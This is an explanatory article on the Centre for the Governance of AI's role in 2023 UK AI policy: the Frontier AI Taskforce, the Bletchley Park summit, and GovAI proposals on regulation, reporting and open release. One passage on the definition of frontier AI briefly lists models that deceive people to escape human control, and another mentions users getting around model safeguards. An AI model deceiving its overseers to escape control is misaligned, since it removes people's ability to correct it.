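# The Centre for the Governance of AI, the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley Park summit, 2023

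## What GovAI, the Taskforce and the summit were

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit that researches AI policy and trains people to work in it. GovAI says it advised UK officials and lent them staff in 2023, while the government was setting up the Frontier AI Taskforce ("the Taskforce") and the AI Safety Summit ("the summit"). The Taskforce was a team inside government responsible for testing the most capable AI models for dangers. The summit was an international meeting on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) housed both the Taskforce and the team preparing the summit.

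The technology in question was the foundation model, an AI model which is trained on broad data and can be used for many purposes. The models behind ChatGPT are familiar examples. "Frontier AI" meant the most capable general-purpose models of the time, though GovAI's researchers and the government defined it differently. Ministers took up the subject quickly. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and announced the summit in June. According to the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, dozens of experts had warned about a week before the announcement that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons can.

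| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Allan Dafoe founds GovAI at Yale University |
| 2018 | GovAI becomes a research centre at the University of Oxford |
| 2021 | GovAI leaves Oxford and becomes a non-profit |
| 2022 | Markus Anderljung of GovAI works in the Cabinet Office on a temporary posting |
| 24 April 2023 | The government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces the summit |
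| 18 June 2023 | The government names Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the Taskforce's chair |
| 4 September 2023 | The government publishes five objectives for the summit |
| 7 September 2023 | The Foundation Model Taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The summit meets; the government confirms that the Taskforce will become the AI Safety Institute |
| 14 February 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute, its present name |

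### GovAI

By its own account, GovAI began at Yale in 2016 and moved to Oxford in 2018. In 2021 it left the university, and Ben Garfinkel took over from Dafoe as director. A reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the founding year as 2018, when GovAI was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The two accounts differ mainly over whether to count the Yale years.

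Through 2023 GovAI still worked under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends a project its legal status and handles its money, although GovAI describes its status after 2021 as "independent". The sponsor was Effective Ventures, and GovAI planned to become a separate legal entity only in 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) is the source for this arrangement and the main source for the organisation's size, finances and dealings with the UK government. The report is partly a fundraising document, with an invitation to donate at the end of its finance pages, so its descriptions of influence deserve more caution than its figures.

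GovAI was a small organisation. In May 2024 it counted 25 people across research and operations. It spent $3.9 million in 2023, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors, $1.1 million on overheads and $200,000 on travel and venues. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, which had given it nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. In the spring of 2024 GovAI expected a new Open Philanthropy grant to cover most of its costs for the next two years. Ajeya Cotra, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, sat on GovAI's advisory board. GovAI acknowledged that it had relied on a few donors and said it wanted a wider range.

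GovAI does two kinds of work. The first is research, and advice to governments and companies based on it. GovAI lists more than 60 outputs between January 2023 and March 2024. The count is high partly because it includes blog posts, opinion articles and papers to which a GovAI researcher was one contributor among many.

The other is training people and helping them into jobs. Early-career researchers come to Oxford for three-month fellowships, and GovAI took 24 of them in 2023, twice as many as the year before. A longer programme offers one-year positions, which 13 people had held since the start of 2023. Some former fellows went on to think tanks or to the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models. Others went to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models the Institute would want to test. Dafoe had also moved to Google DeepMind by 2024.

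### The Taskforce

The Taskforce began mainly as a project for industry rather than safety. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government's press release of April 2023, says the money was to build "sovereign" British capability in foundation models, spread their use across the economy and bring them into public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety and reliability mattered too, but the release presents them chiefly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public, so that people would adopt the technology. Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce.

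By June the emphasis had shifted, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research before the summit as "a key focus" of the coming months. Hogarth had founded a music start-up and a venture capital fund, and since 2018 he had co-written the *State of AI* report, an annual survey of the field. Because he invested in the field, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models.

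The new name in September completed the Taskforce's change of focus. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its mission was to build a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. Its method was model evaluation, which means structured tests of a model's capabilities, including dangerous ones. For instance, a model that writes software well might help an attacker break into computer systems, and one that is good at biology might help someone make a weapon. Hogarth argued that government should do this work because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The older aims formally remained, and twelve days later, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement, the government still expected the Taskforce to strengthen British AI capability and find uses for frontier models in the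 public sector.

The Taskforce was formally an ordinary part of DSIT, though Hogarth liked to call it a start-up inside government. The department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, answered for the spending, and DSIT ministers answered to Parliament. Unusually, Hogarth, as chair, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and to the Secretary of State for the department, then Michelle Donelan. Under him, Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor who kept his post at Oxford, directed the research group, and Ollie Ilott, who came from the Prime Minister's private office, led the group of civil servants.

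Hogarth measured the team's growth in combined years of experience. When he arrived in June, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years in the field. Eleven weeks later Hogarth put the total at 50 years. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) claimed 150 years in its second progress report, on 30 October, and said its research team had three times the capacity it had in September.

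That is fast hiring for a government, but the measure is odd. Hogarth did not explain what counted as frontier experience, or whether part-time academics such as Gal counted in full, and neither progress report contains a headcount. A written answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, gives a figure of 14 researchers at some point after the September change of name. If those 14 were the team with 50 years of experience between them, they averaged about three and a half years each, little more than Rajkumar had.

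### The summit and the institute that followed

When Sunak announced the summit, the plan was loose. Countries, companies and researchers would discuss the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and what they could do about them together. The UK government narrowed this on 4 September with five objectives:

1. agreement on what the risks of frontier AI are and that they call for action;
2. a way to continue international cooperation afterwards, including support for national and international rules;
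3. steps that individual organisations ought to take to make frontier AI safer;
4. possible joint research, for example on evaluating models and on new standards;
5. examples of the good that AI could do around the world if developers build it safely.

The five were aims for discussion and did not commit any country to legislate. The government kept the summit small. According to *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for the public, it would have around 100 participants and focus on two dangers, which were misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government thought other forums could deal better with bias, misinformation and job losses. To hear from more people, it also arranged four official events in October with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society.

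The agenda turned out to be somewhat wider. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, described it to MPs a week later in evidence for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Besides the sessions on misuse, there were sessions on the effects of AI spreading through society, including bias and discrimination. All participants, including China, attended the first day, which ended with a joint declaration. On the second day, Sunak chaired a session on safety testing for a group of like-minded countries, while Donelan chaired a separate session for ministers from all 28 countries. DSIT's *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024), a response to a freedom of information request, gives the cost to the department as £27.7 million, which is more than a quarter of the Taskforce's initial funding.

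The Taskforce became a permanent AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced in late October and the government confirmed on the summit's second day. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the safety research and evaluations, with Hogarth still in the chair. The safety work had barely figured in the April announcement, and the rest of the Taskforce's original purpose, public-sector uses and British capability, stayed with DSIT's policy officials.

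In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then Secretary of State, wrote to the same Commons committee that the new name better matched the institute's work on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime. The name was still in use on 30 November 2026, when de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) mentions an "AI Taskforce", which is a newer body and not a revival of Hogarth's.

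### Two teams in one department

Separate teams ran the Taskforce and the summit, though they shared a department and a deadline, and the Taskforce's researchers prepared ten-minute demonstrations of AI risks for the summit's first day. In October Hogarth wrote that "the Taskforce and Summit teams" in DSIT had between them held talks with more than 30 countries. The summit also drew on staff from outside the department, including teams in the Foreign Office and the UK's diplomatic network, according to another written answer on Parallel Parliament.

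Clifford joined the Taskforce's advisory board as vice-chair. According to the September statement to the UK Parliament, this was to unite the Taskforce's work with the preparations for the summit, which suggests that separate teams were doing the two. His job as Sunak's representative ended the week after the summit, while the Taskforce's research continued in the new institute.

The distinction matters because GovAI writes that it supported DSIT "through secondments" but names no team. A secondment is a temporary posting in which an organisation's employee works inside another body. Someone on secondment to DSIT might have drafted papers for the summit, worked on evaluations with the Taskforce, or done neither. DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants. According to *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), a briefing for a discussion that GovAI co-hosted, DSIT also contained the Office for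 AI, which oversaw the national AI strategy, and a unit that monitored AI risks across government. A secondment to DSIT is therefore not evidence of work for the Taskforce or, on its own, for the summit.

One secondment is more clearly documented. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, worked in the Cabinet Office in 2022 and, according to his GovAI staff profile, advised on the UK's regulatory approach to AI. His posting cannot count as help to DSIT, which was created in February 2023, or to the Taskforce, which the government first announced the following month. It does show that GovAI had connections in Whitehall before ministers turned to frontier AI. GovAI had also sent evidence to the Future of Compute Review, a government study of the computing power that Britain would need. GovAI welcomed the published review but objected that it did not address how to make sure that people used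 that computing power responsibly.

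## What the records say about GovAI's advice and secondments

GovAI's annual report briefly describes its help to the British government in 2023. GovAI writes that it offered "extensive advice to UK policymakers", produced "a number of memos" and gave DSIT "implementation capacity through secondments". It also published a blog post on what the summit should try to achieve, and "offered remarks at the summit itself". Of these, only the blog post is public. GovAI does not say what the memos covered or who received them, how many people it seconded to DSIT or for how long, or who spoke for it at the summit.

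GovAI gives more detail about its American work. In the same part of the report, it names the US government consortium it joined in January 2024, the two staff members who met policymakers in Washington, and the economist, Anton Korinek, who testified at a US Senate forum. It also lists seven pieces of formal policy advice. Six went to US bodies, and the seventh was the response to the UK's Future of Compute Review. This difference may be due more to the two governments than to GovAI, because several of the American documents respond to public calls for comment, while a memo to a British official normally stays private. Still, the only evidence for the memos is GovAI's own account.

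The phrase "implementation capacity" suggests that the secondees helped DSIT carry out work it had already taken on, such as organising and drafting. This is a more modest claim than "extensive advice".

GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) is a little clearer about secondments in 2024. Some team members were seconded to DSIT and some to the AI Security Institute, as GovAI by then called it. The institute was part of DSIT, so GovAI did not need to mention it separately. GovAI did so for 2024 but named only DSIT for 2023, which is weak evidence that the earlier secondees may have worked elsewhere in the department. GovAI also writes that secondments give its research scholars, who hold one-year visiting posts, direct experience of policy, and that some secondments are part-time. If the 2023 secondments followed the same pattern, they could have involved people early in their careers working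 a few days a week.

### The Taskforce's progress reports

The Taskforce published two progress reports before the summit, on 7 September and 30 October 2023. Hogarth wrote both and named many people and organisations in them, but GovAI appears in neither.

He began with an advisory board of seven. Two members were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI. Three came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit.

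Hogarth named only a few of the researchers. Besides Yarin Gal and Nitarshan Rajkumar, the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report mentions David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who was helping to plan the research. In the second report, Hogarth welcomed Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI models, from Humane Intelligence. For the rest of the team, he gave at most some former employers: Microsoft, DeepMind and three AI safety groups (the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety).

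By the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce counted 11 partner organisations.

| Partner | Work with the Taskforce, as Hogarth described it |
|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Assessing risks from models slightly more advanced than the best existing ones |
| Redwood Research and RAND | Helping with the same work |
| Trail of Bits | Studying cybersecurity risks from frontier AI |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Developing evaluations of AI's social effects |
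| Center for AI Safety | Connecting the Taskforce with other scientists |
| Apollo Research | Studying how people might lose control of AI systems |
| OpenMined | Building technical infrastructure for safety research |
| Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific | No description |

Most of this is technical work, which GovAI did not specialise in. The exception is the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways to govern technology. Hogarth named its two founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who joined the Taskforce on secondment, so he was evidently willing to credit a governance organisation and the people it lent. If GovAI had lent the Taskforce someone equally prominent by the end of October, he would have had the same reason to credit them. A junior secondee, or one who worked with the civil servants rather than the researchers, could more easily have gone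 unmentioned.

GovAI's researchers knew several of the people in the two reports. According to GovAI's list of publications, Siddarth and Leung co-wrote the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* with Anderljung, its first author, and 21 others. Andrew Trask, the leader of OpenMined, wrote a paper with Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director. Krueger and Rajkumar later wrote one with Anderljung and others on AI agents, which are systems that can pursue complex goals with little supervision. Co-authorship is common in such a small field and does not show that GovAI influenced any appointment, but GovAI's ideas could have reached the Taskforce through these contacts without a formal partnership.

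### The summit's guest list

One government document that does name GovAI is the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, updated the day before the summit, which includes it among 46 entries for academia and civil society. Being listed was a distinction at a meeting for around 100 participants. Six of the Taskforce's partners also appear under their own names, as do Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, and well-known critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

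The list supports GovAI's claim that it attended, but does not show whether it spoke. GovAI's "remarks" might have been a prepared speech or a comment during a round-table discussion. The list names only organisations, so it cannot be used to identify GovAI's representative. Several people also had more than one affiliation. Korinek was a professor at the University of Virginia, and Robert Trager, who led GovAI's work on international governance, was a fellow of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Both institutions have their own entries on the list.

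### The people behind the claims

The best candidate for one of the unnamed secondees is Ben Clifford, a research scholar at GovAI (not the Matt Clifford who represented Sunak). GovAI writes in a May 2024 staff biography that while there he worked with the UK government on both the summit and the AI Safety Institute. He was also project manager for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an evidence review, chaired by Bengio, that grew out of the summit. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute provided the secretariat for that review, so Clifford must have worked closely with its staff.

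This is the most specific evidence that someone from GovAI helped with the summit, but it comes from GovAI itself and lacks dates and a job title within government. GovAI also doesn't call the work a secondment. "Worked with" could describe a secondee, a contractor or an outside adviser.

Leung's career is much better documented. She helped found GovAI and was its head of research and partnerships, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung* page. She then led governance work at OpenAI and joined the Taskforce from there in October 2023, so she was a recruit and not on loan from GovAI. In his second report, Hogarth praised her work at OpenAI and recommended her doctoral thesis but did not mention GovAI, so the official record does not show that the Taskforce had hired one of GovAI's founders.

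By May 2024 Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 the UK government also appointed her as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and she split her time between Downing Street and the institute (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced her as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the new AI Taskforce.

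GovAI lists her as an affiliate, and it has worked with the institute while she has held senior posts there. In 2024 the two organisations collaborated on papers about safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and jointly held a conference for about 100 people. Her career shows that a founder of GovAI gained real influence in government, but not that GovAI's memos had any influence.

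Other staff biographies mention government work, but none of it was a secondment to DSIT in 2023. Lennart Heim, who studied the computing power behind AI, had advised the British and American governments, but GovAI does not say when or on what. Jonas Schuett advised the UK government on AI regulation before he joined GovAI. Anderljung's Cabinet Office posting was in 2022.

The biographies are also an incomplete record of that year because they cover only the people at GovAI in May 2024. They include nine research scholars, but GovAI had hosted 13 since the start of 2023 and says that several from its first group had already moved on. A secondee could easily be among those missing. GovAI's *Team* page does not supply the missing information, since it gives little more than job titles for current staff.

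### Why GovAI's help could leave so little trace

ART-AI, a doctoral training centre at the University of Bath, documented a secondment more fully than GovAI did. In *Cat Gray seconded as a policy advisor*, it reports that Gray, one of its students, worked in DSIT's Office for AI from March to May 2023. Her main task was an internal policy paper on who should be accountable at each stage of an AI system's life, and she also helped design a workshop for the government's consultation on regulation. GovAI could have published the same kind of detail, unless DSIT or the secondees asked it not to.

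Gray's posting also shows why the Taskforce's reports are a poor place to look for records of policy work. An internal paper on accountability would not have appeared in them. Hogarth was reporting on a research team and openly advertising for more researchers and technical partners, so he had little reason to list the memos that officials elsewhere in DSIT had read or the people helping them plan a conference.

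At a Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing in December 2023, DSIT's permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, told MPs that around 120 people worked in dedicated AI teams (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, said the department had brought in "some members of civil society" as well as people from industry. This fits GovAI's account, but Donelan named no organisations, and nobody at the hearing mentioned GovAI.

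GovAI's absence from these records is fairly good evidence that it was not a formal partner of the Taskforce, since Hogarth listed the partners and had no obvious reason to leave one out. But it is almost no help in judging whether GovAI sent memos to officials or lent people to the team preparing the summit.

### Criticism of the network around GovAI

Some critics saw the government's new interest in AI safety as the work of a small, well-funded network. Laurie Clarke's September 2023 article for Politico was titled *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, using a mocking name for people who think AI could destroy humanity. *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI*, an opinion article published by spiked in late 2023, went further, claiming that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It blamed several movements, including effective altruism, which tries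 to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and argued that they would have remained obscure without money from billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The charge involves GovAI because Moskovitz is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. Funding can explain why an organisation has the staff to write memos, but it doesn't show that ministers followed them. *spiked* treats the government's change of mind as proof of capture, but ministers could also have changed their minds because ChatGPT had appeared and prominent scientists had issued public warnings.

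The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues more carefully, citing Clarke's article, that fears about human survival often drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, and from enforcing existing laws against them. It adds that philanthropists' and governments' interest in those fears ended up strengthening governments' ties to the technology industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies. The AI Now Institute applies this to both the British and American safety institutes, but the two documents it cites for this, about Scale AI and Anthropic, concern the American one.

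However, British evidence of close ties with AI companies is easy to find. The Taskforce depended on companies' voluntary promises of access to their models. Leung came to it directly from OpenAI, ARC Evals had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Heidy Khlaaf, who headed Trail of Bits's work for the Taskforce, had led a safety evaluation at OpenAI. GovAI had similar links. Its founder went to Google DeepMind, and two of the three core staff members whose departures it reported in 2024 had gone to Anthropic.

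However, the Taskforce drew on more than one school of thought. Chowdhury and the Collective Intelligence Project worked on social harms, and intelligence and security officials held three of the first seven seats on the advisory board. The AI Now Institute itself had a place at the summit. Its invitation doesn't show that it influenced the agenda, but the same is true of GovAI's invitation.

According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, all appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, and people who left would face the usual restrictions on their next jobs. At the December hearing, Munby described the process for Hogarth, who was unpaid. She had gone through his investments with him line by line, and the sales he had agreed to would be at each holding's value on the day of his appointment, so that he could not profit from the role. DSIT adapted the process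 for other members according to how much each could affect policy.

Donelan said in defence that anyone who understood frontier AI would "naturally" have some conflicts, since otherwise they would have had nothing to do with the subject. She said people joked that the real experts would fit into one train carriage. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked how DSIT coped when large companies had far more people to lobby it than it had to respond, and she said the recruits from civil society were part of the answer. By that reasoning, someone on loan from GovAI would help balance the companies' influence, though a critic who sees GovAI and the companies as one network would say that person adds to it. GovAI's money in 2023 came from foundations and individual donors, which supports Donelan's view, but its staff have moved to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which supports the critics' view.

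The safeguards that Munby described dealt mainly with shareholdings. A secondee from a non-profit may own no relevant shares but still have an employer to return to, donors that employer wants to please, and friends at the companies under discussion. DSIT's general policy may well cover such interests, but outsiders cannot check how DSIT applied it. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked whether DSIT would publish the outside interests of the institute's leaders. Munby replied that it would not usually go beyond the normal arrangements for civil servants and public appointments, though it might give more details once the sales were complete. When Long Bailey concluded that MPs would just have to take her word for it, Munby said that this was "ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works."

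## What GovAI researchers proposed for frontier AI

GovAI's memos to officials are private, but its researchers published several detailed proposals before the summit, ranging from voluntary safety practices for companies to a system of government licences. Many co-authors worked elsewhere and may not have endorsed every claim, so the proposals show what people at GovAI were arguing for, not an official GovAI position.

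### Safety practices for developers

In spring 2023, the leading developers had no agreed list of safety practices. To find out what such a list might contain, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), all at GovAI, asked experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what certain developers should do. These were mainly developers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does at least as well as people across a wide range of mental tasks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reports replies from 51 of the 92 experts invited (55%). About half of the respondents worked for developers, and most of the rest were in universities or civil society.

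On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement. Support reached 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits, restricting how people may use a model, and "red teaming", in which experts deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Support was weakest for telling other developers before releasing a powerful model (0.4 on a scale from −2, strongly disagree, to 2, strongly agree), avoiding big jumps in capability (0.6) and letting other developers scrutinise one's models (0.7).

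Respondents were also less supportive of involving governments. Registering large training runs with a government body scored 1.1, and notifying one before release scored 0.9. Developers' staff averaged 0.5 on notification and academics averaged 1.5, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few people.

The researchers chose which experts to survey, and they acknowledged a likely bias towards people they already knew. People who cared about the subject may also have been readier to reply. The statements were abstract, so respondents could support outside audits without deciding who pays for them, how much access the auditors get or what happens when a model fails. Schuett and colleagues called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to find practices with enough support to be worth working out in detail. That defence is fair, though the aim is modest.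 The survey is good evidence of what insiders would accept in 2023, but not of what experts in general thought.

One popular statement was that developers should pause work on a model if they find dangerous capabilities in it. It scored 1.6, although developers' staff were less keen (1.4) than everyone else (1.9). A developer that pauses alone risks losing its lead to competitors. Jide Alaga and Schuett addressed this problem in another GovAI paper, *Coordinated Pausing*. Under their proposal, if a half-trained model failed a test by giving real help with making a pathogen, for example, its developer would stop work and warn its competitors, who would stop similar work until they all had adequate safeguards.

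Competition law, however, generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products. A regulator could avoid this problem by ordering a pause, but it would need the power to do so.

### Reports to the government

In June 2023 three developers promised the UK government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone argued in a GovAI blog post that week, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, that officials needed more than access. Access to a finished model comes late in its development, and using a model does not reveal everything about how the developer built it. Developers could also run some tests that the government did not yet have the staff or expertise to run.

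They therefore suggested a voluntary pilot. Developers would send reports to DSIT's Office for AI, but only about models that used especially large amounts of computing power or had unusually general abilities. Each report would cover two subjects:

- **Capabilities:** what the model was for, which tests the developer had run, and the results, including any signs that the model could help with cyber attacks or weapons design.
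- **Computing power:** how much the training used, on which chips, for how long, where and from which provider.

The reports would become more complete as development progressed. A developer planning to start training in January would ideally send the first one by the beginning of December. It would update the report during training, at least a month before release, and after release. A policy manager and two technical experts would analyse the reports and advise regulators, standards bodies and national security planners.

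The staffing plan bears on GovAI's later claims about secondments. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that the experts could come on secondment, and wrote that GovAI would be willing to take part in such secondments or help arrange them. They also suggested that the Taskforce could host the scheme instead. GovAI was therefore openly offering people to DSIT in June 2023, but this does not show that DSIT accepted the offer for this purpose. They had interviewed officials in the Office for AI and several other parts of government while preparing the proposal, so some officials had probably heard the idea before it was published.

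Mulani and Whittlestone acknowledged that sensitive details might leak to competitors or criminals, and that developers might avoid tests whose results they would then have to report. In response, they proposed a small team with strict security, and promises about how the government would use the information, perhaps including some protection from legal liability.

The second answer is only partly convincing. A developer with an alarming test result has the most reason to keep quiet, and legal protection would not spare it embarrassment or a delayed launch. A voluntary scheme therefore works least well in the most important cases. In *Regulating AI in the UK*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, another British research organisation, instead urged the government to set aside parliamentary time for laws on foundation models "as soon as possible". Mulani and Whittlestone preferred to start with a voluntary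 scheme partly because they feared that mandatory or duplicate requests would produce less information of lower quality.

### Two definitions of frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples were models that produce highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carry out catastrophic cyber attacks, deceive people to escape human control, or let a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon.

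The government's introduction to the summit defined frontier AI differently, as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

A model can count as frontier AI under one definition but not the other. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, met the government's definition because no other model was clearly better. Its status was doubtful under the July definition, since Anderljung and colleagues thought that existing models did not yet appear to have such dangerous capabilities. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. A model that could help a novice make a weapon would still meet their definition after better models appeared, but it would no longer meet the government's.

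The government's definition is easier to apply, because officials can compare models without first working out how dangerous they are, but GovAI's is closer to the reason for regulating. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their wording was too imprecise for a law. As a practical substitute, they considered a threshold of 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations in training, probably more than any developer had used by then. They also noted that some co-authors preferred to define frontier AI as development that pushes beyond existing capabilities, which is close to the definition the government later chose.

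This resemblance is weak evidence that the paper influenced the government. The government used "frontier" in its ordinary sense, and it had already mentioned "frontier systems" when it announced the summit in June, a month before the paper came out. Workshop participants had seen a draft before publication, so some of the paper's ideas could have reached officials earlier, but nothing in the public record shows that they did.

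### Standards, reporting and licences

*Frontier AI Regulation* is the most ambitious of these proposals. British policy at the time was to regulate the uses of AI through existing bodies, such as those for medicines or finance. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why this would not be enough for frontier AI:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, though researchers dispute this, and users find others after release. For example, they discovered that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step.
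- **Misuse after release.** Users keep finding ways around safeguards, and the same ability can be harmless or harmful. A model that writes good advertising copy can also write propaganda.
- **Rapid spread.** Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one is far cheaper. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted it online without permission.

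The paper proposes a three-part response. Experts, companies and civil society would agree on safety standards. Regulators would learn what developers were doing through disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. Governments would enforce the standards through fines and other penalties or, for the riskiest work, licensing.

A licence to release a model would work much like the approval of a new medicine. The developer would have to show that it had met the standards before selling the model widely. Anderljung and colleagues also considered licences for training, since someone might steal a dangerous model before its release, or the developer might use it internally without releasing it. They compared a training licence to the special permission American law requires for testing experimental aircraft. They did not want licences for the models of 2023, and thought licences were justified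 only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate.

The initial standards called for scrutiny by outside experts and a risk assessment that would determine how the developer could release the model. Monitoring would continue after release, with a lighter risk assessment about every three months.

| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer would do |
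|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | Release it with no extra limits |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that can summarise large amounts of research but has no new ideas | Monitor it closely, perhaps for a year, and keep copies away from high-risk groups |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Check who the customers are, block dangerous uses and limit modification |
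| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably control | An assistant that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture | Withhold it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

Critics worried that such a system would favour large companies. Big developers can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more income, and they have the experts whom regulators need to write standards. This worry is more pointed because seven of the paper's 24 authors were affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and an eighth had contributed while working as a contractor for OpenAI. Only four were affiliated with GovAI.

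Anderljung and colleagues accepted that licensing could concentrate power and that companies might capture the regulator. They suggested exempting models below the computing threshold, helping smaller organisations with their costs and enforcing competition law. Regulators would need their own experts, and officials would have to wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated. The exemption works well for the many small companies that build products on other people's models, but less well for a new company that wants to compete at the frontier. If it could afford the computing power, it could probably afford to comply, but it would have to meet standards that its established competitors had helped to write.

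Others, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, objected that governments should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a GovAI study of British AI policy, replied that most safety regulation covers both. Aircraft manufacturers have to meet standards, and so do airlines and pilots. The comparison shows that regulating manufacturers is normal, but it is less useful for working out how to regulate AI developers. Inspectors can test an aircraft for its known purpose, while a general-purpose model has countless possible uses, and *Frontier AI Regulation* described the available tests as at an early stage.

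### Limits on open release

A licensing system would have to deal with open release, in which a developer puts a model online for anyone to download, study and change. The practice was already common in 2023. Meta, its best-known advocate, released Llama 2 that July. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first.

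The researchers agreed that openness had worked well for ordinary software. When outsiders can read a program's code, they find flaws, and the owner can usually fix them quickly. Flaws in AI models are harder to find and fix, and nobody can make users install the corrected version. The developer also cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, and any of them can remove its safeguards or train it further for a harmful purpose.

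Defenders of openness answered that restrictions slow innovation, prevent outsiders from checking models and leave a few large companies in control. Seger and colleagues took these points seriously and looked for safer ways to get the benefits of openness. A developer could release a model in stages, give researchers and auditors special access, or give the public a say in important decisions. They also argued that where the stakes were high enough, governments should be able to enforce limits through liability law, fines or licences.

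These alternatives help safety research more than they distribute power. An auditor with special access can examine a model thoroughly, but only on the company's terms, whereas someone with a downloaded copy needs nobody's permission. Seger and colleagues conceded that their alternatives had shortcomings, and that existing models were arguably not yet dangerous enough to justify restrictions. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous a model has to be before the harm from misuse outweighs the harm from concentrated control, and whether anyone can tell before release that a model has reached that point.

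Another weakness of national limits is that a British ban on releasing a dangerous model would not stop people in Britain from downloading one released elsewhere. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that Chinese developers were increasingly releasing models openly and that most leading developers were outside British jurisdiction.

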